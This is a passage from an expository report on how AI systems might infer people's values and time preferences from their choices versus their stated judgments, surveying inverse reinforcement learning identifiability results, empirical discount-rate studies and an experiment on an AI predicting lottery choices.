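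A researcher can sometimes combine several exclusion restrictions and keep only the discount factor that satisfies them all. Exclusion restrictions also make a dynamic choice model testable, since some patterns of choice would contradict them. Without them, the model can fit any pattern. But all of this assumes that the random errors have a known form. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that every discount factor between zero and one becomes possible again if a researcher assumes almost nothing about the errors.

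### Goals that fit the same actions

AI researchers often fix the discount factor in advance and try to recover the reward. Many rewards still fit. For example, take any number Φ(s) for each situation and define a new reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Suppose a person's rewards are changed so that they gain a bonus for an action that leads to a new situation and lose it on leaving that situation. The gains and losses cancel, so the best plan doesn't change. AI researchers call this potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), it is the only ambiguity that remains about the rewards when the learner knows the discount factor and how actions lead to new situations.

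A learner watches Rosa walk to work over a bridge every morning. One explanation is that she wants to reach the office. Another is that she wants to reach the office but also gets five points for turning north out of her door, towards the bridge, and loses five points when she steps off it. Without discounting, both explanations predict the same walk. Then roadworks divert the northern road along the river, and it no longer reaches the bridge. Under the second explanation, Rosa would still turn north, because she would get the five points and no longer lose them at the bridge.

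This is the same problem as in the growth table. Several sets of values predict the same behaviour under the conditions the learner has observed, but different behaviour once those conditions change. An AI system that acts on inferred goals is likely to change those conditions by offering people options they never had.

The ambiguity is often harmless in practice. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing routes. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Most roads stay the same, so a reward that predicts well now will usually keep predicting well. Even when conditions change, some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data, and a developer can check for this before relying on them.

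Predicting someone's behaviour well doesn't show that a learner has found their values. Rawat and Rust mention a trivial method that sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. It fits the data perfectly by treating everything people do as something they like doing for its own sake. Under this method, someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day counts as liking smoking, even if they keep trying to quit.

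### Goals and mistakes

A learner needs some idea of how people go wrong before it can recognise that the smoker may be acting against her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could work this out from behaviour too. They split a person into a reward and a planner, both of which the learner has to find. The planner contains all the reasoning and biases that turn the reward into actions.

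Any reward at all can fit, if the learner pairs it with a suitable planner. Scientists facing many theories that fit the same data usually prefer the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Three absurd explanations come out very short:

- The person has no goals and just behaves this way.
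- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what she is doing, and succeeds.
- At every moment, the person wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and fails.

Favouring simpler explanations favours the absurd ones, because each requires only a description of the behaviour and a line or two more. A realistic explanation has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

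Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A sensible explanation of a Go champion's moves is that he wants to win and plans well. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation in which he wants to lose but plans so badly that he keeps winning. This explanation predicts the same moves and is almost exactly as short. Watching more games wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

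The reversal follows almost directly from the definitions, provided that adding a minus sign takes little code in the chosen programming language. The claim that a realistic explanation must be longer is a less certain conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how complex human biases are. A simple theory of human error could prove it wrong, but the reversed explanation would still exist.

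People interpret one another's behaviour and often agree about who made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a learner needs some that don't come from observation.

The theorem still applies if we ask the champion what he wants, because speech is a form of behaviour. A man who wants to lose and always says the opposite of what he means would also tell an interviewer that he wants to win. An AI that learns from considered judgments therefore has to assume that people are mostly sincere and know what they value. This is usually easier to defend than assuming that people's savings reflect their values.

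Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids this theorem by starting with a fixed model of behaviour, such as noisy-rational choice, but the learner then depends on that model being right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows mathematically that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if a woman picks tea over coffee 50.5% of the time and the learner estimates 49.5%, it will conclude that she prefers coffee.

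This error may matter little, since someone who chooses almost at random may not care much which drink she gets. Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores the overall strength of preferences, so reversing a faint preference counts as a complete failure. Other errors are more serious. If a learner wrongly assumes that Maya's employer offers a generous pension scheme, it may take her failure to join as proof of impatience.

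In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think nobody will ever build a completely accurate model of how human preferences lead to behaviour. But they cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. This suggests that improving these models is worthwhile even if they never become perfect.

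### $100 today or $110 tomorrow

Present bias shows how much the model of behaviour matters. Suppose Nina gives full weight to money she can have today and 70% weight to money at any later date. She takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $77 to her. If she is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, she chooses the $110, because the two are worth $70 and $77 to her. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

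A learner sees only the first choice and assumes that Nina discounts at a constant daily rate without making errors. If γ is her daily discount factor, then

100 > 110γ, so γ < 0.91

Compounded daily for a year, a discount factor of 0.91 shrinks to less than a trillionth. The learner therefore infers that Nina would rather have a cent today than a billion dollars next year, when she would actually give up as much as $700 million today for that billion. An assistant acting on this inference would drain her pension to pay for small purchases now.

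Showing the learner Nina's second choice doesn't necessarily help. With constant discounting and no errors, that choice requires a daily discount factor above 0.91, which contradicts her first choice. A learner that allows for random errors can explain both choices, but the explanation that fits best is wrong. At a daily factor of 0.8, the two distant payments are worth 12 cents and 11 cents today, so Nina would hardly care which she got and her choice between them would be nearly random. This gives her pair of choices a probability of about 50%. If she is patient and took the $100 by mistake, the probability is at most 25%, however prone to error she is. The learner therefore still infers that she is extremely impatient. It would also predict that she waits for the larger distant payment only half the time, so a designer who saw her wait every time would know that something was wrong.

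A learner that allows for present bias can do much better. It models Nina's choices with two numbers, a weight b on everything that isn't immediate and a daily discount factor γ, and varies the amounts offered until she switches. She will give up $100 today only for more than about $143 tomorrow, so b × γ is 0.7. She will give up $100 on day 30 for anything over $100 on day 31, so γ is 1 and b must be 0.7.

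Real data rarely include such offers. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied what researchers can learn from ordinary choices when people foresee their own present bias. With two exclusion restrictions, the data usually narrow the two numbers to a small set of possible pairs. But in the paper's simulations, only the product b × γ was easy to estimate precisely, because the two numbers affect ordinary choices so similarly that separating them takes a great deal of data. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for reversals like Nina's, or for people who pay to restrict their own future options, such as savers who lock their money away.

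The gap between the two dates also matters. If Nina will wait from day 30 to day 31 to get $101 instead of $100, the learner knows only that her daily discount factor is above 0.99. Compounded over a year, that means she could still value next year's dollar at only three cents. To find out how much she values money a year away, the learner has to watch her make choices that involve waiting that long.

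Even perfect data on Nina's choices would not reveal why she makes them. Suppose Omar has no present bias but believes that people break 30% of their promises to pay later, however long or short the delay. Like Nina, he values $110 tomorrow at $77 and waits for the larger of two distant payments, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. Omar and Nina make the same choice every time, but they need different help. A written guarantee would solve Omar's problem, while Nina might want a savings account that she can't open early.

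### Temptation and planning

People with present bias can anticipate it or fail to, which gives a learner more information about them but also more ways to make mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that considers both possibilities. It assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd), and it estimates k along with the person's preferences, beliefs and random errors.

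In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but on the way she passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner that ignores present bias has to treat Alice's route as an error, since someone who wanted doughnuts all along could have gone to a closer branch of the doughnut shop.

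Evans and colleagues then gave their learner three journeys by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The learner estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. When the same method did not allow for present bias, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The 59% figure also rises if the designers expect fewer random errors.

When 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, they gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice yielded to temptation and Beth avoided it. But these people had seen earlier journeys that suggested a preference for the café. Their agreement also shows only that people share the learner's assumptions, one of which is that a person really prefers whichever meal is better once delay no longer counts. Someone who thinks the pleasure of a doughnut right now should count in full would interpret Alice's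 visit differently, without disputing anything about her route.

If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another explanation for her detour is that she was heading there and didn't know it was closed. The learner can keep both possibilities open, but more observations of the same walk won't necessarily show which is right.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, worked out what a learner can recover in general from people whose discount rate isn't constant. Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that have a reward of 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is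 the immediate step and gets the full weight, so going through with it is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and she would rather go home.

Whether someone buys a gym membership and uses it depends on how she plans. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that she would do the same, so she never buys it. All three have the same reward and discount the future in the same way, so a learner that is wrong about how someone plans can easily misjudge what she wants.

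Skalse and Abate proved that knowing how a person plans still isn't enough to recover their values. In nearly every environment, for any reward there is another that produces identical behaviour in someone with hyperbolic discounting but leads to a different best plan under constant discounting, unless the two kinds of discounting treat the first step of delay alike. This holds even with unlimited data. To help Nina plan as she would without her present bias, an assistant has to switch from hyperbolic to constant discounting. It may still pick the right reward, but it can't rule out the wrong one from her behaviour in that one environment.

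### What would narrow the answer

Learners can get richer data than a list of purchases. If Tom locks his savings away in January and tries to withdraw them in March, the January decision is evidence that he foresaw the temptation, and good evidence that his impatience comes from present bias rather than a steady lack of interest in the future. But a learner that follows the January decision still assumes that people's plans should count for more than their impulses.

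Observing people in varied environments can reduce the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her reward up to a constant. If the learner had watched Rosa both before and after the roadworks, it would have found out whether she likes turning north. A related approach restricts what the reward can depend on. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained by imitation failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. Another robot, whose training separated its goal from the effects of its movements, developed a new way to crawl.

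These methods assume that people pursue the same goals in each environment and pursue them reasonably well. The second assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If a Go champion longed to lose but always won, watching him in more tournaments would not reveal what he wanted.

Designers can also model mistakes explicitly, as Evans and colleagues did, or train a system to learn how people make them. Either way, someone has to decide which behaviour is a mistake, whether by specifying the model or by supplying examples in which the true goal is known. People's choices also change as they learn. A newcomer who tries every café in town may be looking for one she likes, so her early visits are poor evidence of her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier attempts to model human error assumed that a person's way of choosing stays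 fixed.

The remaining reply is to keep the learner uncertain, as Russell proposes, so that it asks questions and avoids drastic actions. This is a sensible safeguard against many of the errors above. An assistant unsure whether Nina was very impatient or merely tempted would ask before touching her pension. But uncertainty can't replace assumptions about which goals are plausible. If a learner gives equal weight to every goal and its exact opposite, every action has an expected value of zero, and it has no reason to prefer helping Nina to harming her. Watching her won't help, since both goals fit everything she does. Its designers have to give the opposite goal less weight from the start, on the assumption that people don't systematically act against what they want.

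## How far behaviour and judgment differ about the future

Behaviour alone cannot show how much people value the future, but researchers can compare the discount rates that people's actions imply with the rates people state or recommend. The measurements only partly fit the expectation that people act less patiently than they speak. Rates inferred from behaviour run from about 1% a year to more than 200%, while the typical answers in surveys run from zero to about 17%. Both sources give high rates over a few years and much lower ones over a century.

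### Choices over a few years

Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Melonie Williams offered Danish adults real money at dates between one month and about three years away, and in 2002 they reported an average discount rate of 28% a year. Someone with that rate would want $344 in five years to give up $100 now.

Shoppers can look even less patient. A buyer who won't pay $100 extra for an appliance that saves $20 of electricity a year for ten years is discounting future savings at more than 15% a year. American studies of such purchases found rates of 17% to 20% for air conditioners, 138% for freezers and 243% for electric water heaters. It is hard to believe that people are that much less patient when they buy a freezer than when they buy an air conditioner. Many buyers probably didn't know the running costs, or didn't believe the label.

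*The Personal Discount Rate* (Pleeter and Warner, 2001) studied something close to an experiment with much larger sums. Over 65,000 people who left the United States armed forces during the cuts of the early 1990s could choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. A typical offer was $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. At the 7% interest rate of the time, the yearly payments were worth at least $37,000. Over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel still took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

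Warner returned to the subject with two colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the American government. In *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*, Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017) estimated that the average rate in the severance choice was 12% to 13% after inflation. They compared this with a choice between a better pension and $30,000 in cash, which service members made in their fifteenth year of service from 2001 to 2007. That choice implied an average rate of only 5.7%, with 4.3% for officers and 7.2% for enlisted personnel.

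Horowitz and colleagues think circumstances explain much of the difference. The severance programme began suddenly, during a recession, and many people leaving needed cash to live on. Those choosing a pension still had a job and could plan ahead. A third of the enlisted personnel in the pension study also paid into a savings plan that earned 3% to 5% after inflation, with no employer contribution, so at least those savers probably discounted the future at less than 5.7%.

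These estimates affected how much money people received. Congress had told the Department of Defense to use service members' average personal discount rates when it converted part of a pension into a lump sum, and the department chose 6.99%. At that rate, a retiree who gives up $1,000 a year for twenty years gets about $10,600. At 2.5%, the return the department expected on its own pension fund, the same retiree would get $15,600. The lump sum is optional, but the government pays less to those who take it because service members' past choices had looked impatient.

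### Bonds, and leases that outlast their buyers

Financial markets give far lower rates. The inflation-protected bonds in the Green Book review paid about 2%. In 2017, American lotteries that let winners swap yearly payments for cash used a rate of about 1% after inflation.

In theory, a choice between $100 today and $150 next year should reveal only the interest rate. Anyone who can borrow at 10% should take the $150, however impatient she is, because she can borrow $100 today, repay $110 next year and keep the other $40. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, conclude that money experiments measure the return people demand on a payment. Such an experiment measures impatience about consumption only if people spend each payment on the day it arrives, and most don't. Measures of time preference also predict little, nearly always explaining less than 5% of the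 differences between people in behaviour that involves the future.

The property markets in Britain and Singapore are among the few where buyers put a price on something a century away. Many homes there are sold as leaseholds, which the buyer owns for a fixed number of years, and others as freeholds, which the buyer owns forever. The difference in price between a 100-year lease and a freehold on an identical home is what buyers will pay today for the use of the home after year 100. Giglio, Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel used this difference to estimate how buyers value the distant future. Their data covered 8 million sales in Britain and 380,000 in Singapore, according to *Discount Rates for the Very Long Run*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The 100-year leases sold for 10% to 15% less than freeholds, and leases of more than 700 years sold for the same price as freeholds.

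A simple formula shows what this gap implies. If rents grow at a steady rate h and buyers discount them at r, the share of a freehold's value that comes from after year T is

e^(−(r − h)T)

With T at 100, a share of 10% means r is 2.3 percentage points above rent growth, and a share of 15% means it is 1.9 points above. Since rents grow slowly in the long run, Giglio and Maggiori put the discount rate for income that distant below 2.6%. If buyers discounted at 6% and expected rents to grow at 0.7%, a 100-year lease on a £300,000 house would be £1,500 cheaper than the freehold, but the actual difference is £30,000 to £45,000.

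Preventing the $1 million flood a century from now would be worth about $77,000 at 2.6%, compared with $2,900 at 6%. By this measure, behaviour favours the future much more than the severance payments suggested. But it doesn't show that home buyers care about the people of 2126. A buyer may pay more for a freehold because she expects to sell it in ten years to somebody who will also pay more for it, and none of the owners has to think about anyone's welfare a century from now.

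Severance choices and leases both involve large sums of real money but imply very different discount rates, so an economist can't choose between them using the rule that acts are more reliable than words.

### What experts recommend

In the best-known survey of expert judgment, *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked over 200 academics who had published on discounting to imagine advising an international organisation on projects with effects more than 100 years away.

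The median recommendation for the social discount rate was 2% and the mean was 2.3%, with answers ranging from 0% to 10%. More than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. For pure time preference (δ), the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore reject the IPCC's 2014 statement that experts broadly agree on a δ of zero or near zero.

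Philosophers surveyed about discounting recommended rates similar to economists', though they might be expected to recommend lower ones. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject and compared their answers with those of 197 economists. The philosophers' median δ was zero, as expected, but their median social discount rate was 2.4%, slightly above the economists'. The two groups' mean rates were almost identical at 2.27%. All but one of the philosophers were comfortable with a rate of 2%.

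Nesje and colleagues heard from only 29 philosophers. Just 15 of them gave any numbers, and some questions got as few as ten answers. The 64% who chose a δ of zero are fewer than ten people. Philosophers who declined to give numbers may also hold different views about the future from those who gave them.

Expert judgment also depends partly on behaviour. On average, economists said ethical questions should get 61.5% of the weight in setting the social discount rate and market returns 38.5%, while philosophers said ethical questions should get 78.5%. Half of the philosophers recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate.

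### What the public says

Most people have no opinion about the elasticity of marginal utility, so researchers ask them to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed 3,000 American households by telephone. In a typical question, respondents chose which of two pollution programmes the government should fund, one that would save 100 lives now or one that would save 200 lives in 25 years. A second question changed the numbers so that the researchers could estimate the point at which people switched.

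| Years ahead | Median discount rate for lives |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.8% |

The median respondent treated one life saved today as equal to 2.3 lives saved in five years, or about 44 lives saved in a hundred years. Of the respondents, 47% would rather save 100 people now than 7,000 people a century later. About 10% would rather save fewer people in the future than more people today.

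These rates are more comparable to δ than to the full social discount rate, because the argument that an extra dollar does less for a rich person doesn't apply to staying alive. A δ of 0.5%, the experts' median, gives a death in a hundred years 61% of the weight of a death today. The public's answers put that weight at about 2%. The experts and the public were both judging what society should do, yet their answers are much further apart than the experts' 2% discount rate and the 2.6% rate from property leases.

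More recent surveys suggest that people care more about future generations. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* surveyed nearly 10,000 people in Britain, who chose between policies that would help their own, their children's or their grandchildren's generation. Only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation, whether the policies concerned saving lives or flood protection.

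Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, had 2,405 British adults choose between pairs of imaginary policies that differed in cost, lives saved and delay. People preferred earlier results. Among those over 55, a policy was 32 percentage points less likely to be chosen if its results came in a hundred years rather than ten. But the number of lives saved mattered more than the delay, and people much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes.

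That preference is consistent with discounting future lives. The larger policy saves 200 times as many people, so over a century anyone who discounts lives at less than 5.4% a year would prefer it. Someone with the median rate in the American survey, 3.8%, would have made the same choice, so the two surveys may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked Americans how many future generations people should have in mind when making collective decisions. They counted a generation as 25 years. Most respondents' answers averaged about nine generations, or 225 years, while the one-fifth of respondents who showed equal concern for near and distant people averaged nineteen. Individual answers varied enormously. The averages also don't provide a discount rate, since a person can keep the ninth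 generation in mind and still give it very little weight.

The next table puts the main measurements together, with behaviour first and statements after it.

| Source | Method | People | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, Lau and Williams | Choices between real payments | Danish adults | 1 to 37 months | 28% |
| Pleeter and Warner | Lump sum or yearly severance pay | Over 65,000 US service members | About 14 to 30 years | 12% to 13% after inflation |
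| Horowitz and colleagues | Cash or a better pension | US service members in their fifteenth year | Retirement | 5.7% after inflation |
| Bond market, June 2026 | Yields on inflation-protected bonds | Investors in British government debt | Length of the bond | 1.7% to 2.2% |
| Giglio and Maggiori | Prices of leases and freeholds | Home buyers in Britain and Singapore | Over 100 years | Below 2.6% |
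| Cropper and colleagues | Telephone questions about saving lives | US households | 5 years | 16.8% for lives |
| Cropper and colleagues | The same | Maryland households | 100 years | 3.8% for lives |
| Barnfield | Choices between imaginary policies | 2,405 British adults | Up to 100 years | Sooner is better, but more lives matter more |
| Law and colleagues | Number of generations to consider | About 600 Americans | 25 years per generation | About 9 for most people |
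| Drupp and colleagues | Recommendations for public projects | Over 200 experts, mostly economists | Over 100 years | Median of 2%, with δ at 0.5% |
| Nesje and colleagues | The same | Up to 15 philosophers | Over 100 years | Median of 2.4%, with δ at 0% |

The first and last rows show a huge gap between behaviour and judgment, but they also differ in how far ahead people were looking, whose money was at stake and how much the people knew about discounting. For a horizon of a century, the rates for money are all between about 2% and 2.6%.

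### How much depends on the wording

The telephone surveys asked people to choose between present and future lives, but many based their answers on what they expected to happen in the future. Among people in the Washington area who always chose the present, 31% said that technology would make it easier to save people later, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Neither group was necessarily giving future people less weight. Someone who expects a cure for cancer by 2100 may think the 7,000 won't need the programme.

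Later, 401 people answered several differently worded versions of the question. Their answers changed a lot with the wording, because some versions raised considerations such as uncertainty and others excluded them. With many of the wordings, people showed no preference for the present generation over later ones. An AI system that learned from the telephone survey alone would conclude that the public cares about a life in 2126 about a fortieth as much as a life today. If it learned from one of the other wordings instead, it might conclude that the public cares about both equally.

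Answers to questions about money depend just as much on how the question is worded. Researchers asked one group of people how much money in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000, a discount rate of about 17%. When they asked how much money today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, a rate of 2.3%. Both questions measure the same discount rate, yet the gap between the results is as large as many of the gaps between behaviour and judgment.

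Some people may not be weighing the future when they answer. When asked what amount in n years would be worth the same to them as $100 today, people very commonly answer $100 times n. A researcher can turn that answer into a discount rate, but it is probably just a quick way to get through the question.

The newer surveys have their own problems. Law and colleagues began their question by telling people that protecting the world for future generations is a "universal value that most people share," which makes it awkward to answer zero. In another of their experiments, people imagined picking up broken glass on a hiking trail so that nobody would get hurt, then read and wrote about arguments that future people matter. The point at which average concern became very low moved from about 250 years in the future to 1,000.

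People's concern for future generations rose by only about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider small to medium. It looks like an enormous change of values because concern declines slowly after the first few generations, so a small rise can move the cut-off by centuries. It is unclear whether the exercise distorted people's views or improved them. A supporter of considered judgment could say the second answer is better, because moral philosophers take the exercise's arguments seriously. However, the exercise offered no arguments on the other side, such as Arrow's point about how much an impartial society would have to save.

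### Hypothetical bias

Even a clearly worded question may get a misleading answer if nothing depends on the answer. Economists have argued about this since the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Most Americans would never visit that coast, so their purchases couldn't show how much they cared about it. Economists instead asked them what they would pay to prevent another spill, a method called contingent valuation. The answers could affect how much Exxon owed.

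Critics doubted that such survey answers expressed values at all. William Desvousges and colleagues found that people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000. In 1993, a government panel led by Arrow and Robert Solow accepted well-designed surveys as a starting point for deciding damages, provided that researchers asked people to vote on a specific payment and reminded them what else they could do with the money.

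Researchers have compared what people say they would pay with what they pay when the offer is real. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 such studies in 2005. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, although a few studies found much larger differences.

If people overstate by a factor of k what they would pay today for a benefit T years away, the discount rate inferred from their answers is too low by ln(k)/T. For a given k, the error is smaller over longer horizons.

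| Overstatement | Error over 5 years | Error over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 6 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| 3 times | 22 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |

Hypothetical bias could therefore account for a large part of the gap in short-run rates, but it can't explain the gap between the experts' 2% and the Danish experiment's 28% over a century. That would require people to overstate what they would pay by a factor of about seven billion. An error of 1.1 percentage points still matters for policy, because it would cut the value of preventing the flood from $138,000 to $46,000.

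There is little direct evidence on how this bias affects discounting. By 2002, only two studies had compared real and imaginary payments at different dates. Both found lower discount rates for the imaginary payments, but in one the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and the other used different procedures for the two groups.

### Why behaviour and judgment might differ

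People may behave impatiently by mistake. The freezer buyers are an example if they didn't know what electricity would cost them, and so is a person with thousands of dollars in a bank account earning 4% who would take $100 today over $150 next year. In these cases the stated judgment is probably the better guide. But people also make mistakes in what they say, as the two answers about $100 in thirty years showed, so errors in behaviour are not enough reason to prefer statements.

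Other people know what they want but can't afford it. Jerry Hausman found in 1979 that households with incomes below $10,000 bought air conditioners as if they discounted the future at 39%, compared with 8.9% for those earning $25,000 to $35,000. A family that can't borrow $100 can't buy the efficient model, however much it cares about next year. A 1983 study of an imaginary energy-saving device found no such effect of income. That would be expected if constraints are the cause, since people don't need cash to say they would buy something. The difference between the two military choices also fits this explanation. An AI system that took poor people's purchases as evidence of their values would conclude that they care less about their futures than rich people do.

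People may be consistent even when their private choices differ from their public judgments, because they are answering different questions, as Ana was when she saved and when she voted. The best way to test this is to keep the method fixed and change only the question. Cropper and colleagues did this by asking the same people about lives saved by the government and about an imaginary lottery prize for themselves. Over five years, the median discount rate was 16.8% for lives and 20% for money. People who always chose the immediate prize also tended to discount lives more.

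This is fairly strong evidence that changing from a private question to a public one makes little difference over short periods. In Gregory Howard's 2013 experiment, *Discounting for Personal and Social Payments*, however, people were more patient about payments for others than for themselves. The lottery comparison also involved two different goods. A careful test would use money in both questions, as Howard did, and cover periods much longer than five or ten years.

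Most of the evidence suggests that people don't answer public questions selfishly, which might otherwise have explained why the lottery and the pollution programmes gave such similar rates. In the American survey, the 40% of people who said they had thought about how the programmes would affect them or their families were no more likely than the others to choose the present. Barnfield looked for a sudden drop in support once a policy's benefits would arrive after the respondent's death, but found only a steady decline. Parents answered much as people without children did.

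Barnfield suspects that people discount distant policies because they doubt the promised benefits will arrive. In an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of people chose 100 Dutch florins now over 110 in a month. When both payments had only a 50% chance of arriving, 39% chose the earlier one. In the first choice, people may have taken the smaller sum because only the immediate payment was certain.

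Social distance may matter as well. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, by Law, Amormino and colleagues, studied 5,801 people and found that how much they discounted benefits to socially distant people predicted their judgments about future generations better than how much they discounted delayed benefits. This supports the philosophers' objection to inferring δ from savings. How people treat strangers alive today would be better behavioural evidence than how much they save.

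The least flattering explanation is that people say they care about the future because it sounds good and requires no sacrifice. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* compared two measures of patience. In one, people described how willing they were to give something up now for a later benefit. In the other, they divided money between earlier and later payments. People who called themselves patient were more likely to support policies with long-term benefits, but they also approved more of a policy that had no clear connection with time, so they may have been giving agreeable answers to everything. How people divided the money predicted none of their policy views, although measures of that kind rarely predict much.

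A wish to sound good can't fully explain what people say about the future, because they often give answers that don't sound good. Someone trying to impress an interviewer is unlikely to say they would let 7,000 people die to save 100. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, found that Americans think their compatriots care less about future generations than they do. In an article about this work, Law and Syropoulos note that people rarely mention such concern in everyday conversation. If people expressed it mainly to win approval, we would expect them to mention it more often.

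### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that the gap will shrink under different conditions.

| Explanation | What a researcher could change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Show people the interest rate their choice implies and let them choose again | Behaviour moves towards stated judgment |
| Constraints | Offer a cheap loan, or study people with plenty of savings | Behaviour becomes more patient and statements stay the same |
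| Different questions | Ask about private and public money, with the same sums and dates | The gap follows the question, whether people act or speak |
| Cheap talk | Make some answers binding, chosen at random afterwards | Statements move towards behaviour |

These tests are this report's own proposal, and one experiment could combine several of them. Suppose researchers offer 4,000 people a choice between $100 now and $150 in five years. Half choose for themselves, and half choose for a town's flood defences. In each half, some people make a real choice and the rest only say what they would choose. If the people choosing for the town are more patient whether or not the choice is real, they are answering a different question from the people choosing for themselves. If only the people making imaginary choices are patient, it is more likely that they are claiming patience they would not act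 on. The researchers could then offer loans or an explanation of interest rates to some of the people making real choices about their own money.

Most of the existing evidence covers only one or two of these groups, so all four explanations are still plausible. The experiment could also settle the matter only for short horizons, because nobody can pay a participant in 2126 or convincingly promise that a fund will still exist then. Doubts about delivery would again affect the answers. For choices a century ahead, property leases may be about as close as researchers can get to observing real behaviour.

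## What AI systems learn from each source

The discounting studies measured people's own actions and answers. Fewer studies examine AI systems that learned from such evidence. In the most direct comparison, *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Monash University economists Ellis and Huang (2026) asked whether an AI chooses better for someone after seeing that person's past choices or after reading their instructions.

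### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for instance a certain sum or a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them, with their earlier choices still on screen. People's bonuses depended partly on the AI's picks, so they had a reason to write clearly. They then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. The AI was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One copy saw a person's first 13 choices, another saw the instructions, and both predicted the later choices.

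| What the AI had to go on | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easiest choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The choices led to more accurate predictions than the instructions did, but the difference, though statistically solid, was less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they weren't the easiest ones. The language model also wasn't especially good at learning from behaviour. When Ellis and Huang fitted a standard noisy-rational model of attitudes to risk to the same 13 choices, it predicted 75% of the later ones.

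People's own instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to write down. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI-written ones averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices themselves. So written instructions can contain the information needed. But the AI wrote its instructions from the person's choices, so they are behavioural data in prose form. The result doesn't show how well people would do if somebody helped them explain their preferences.

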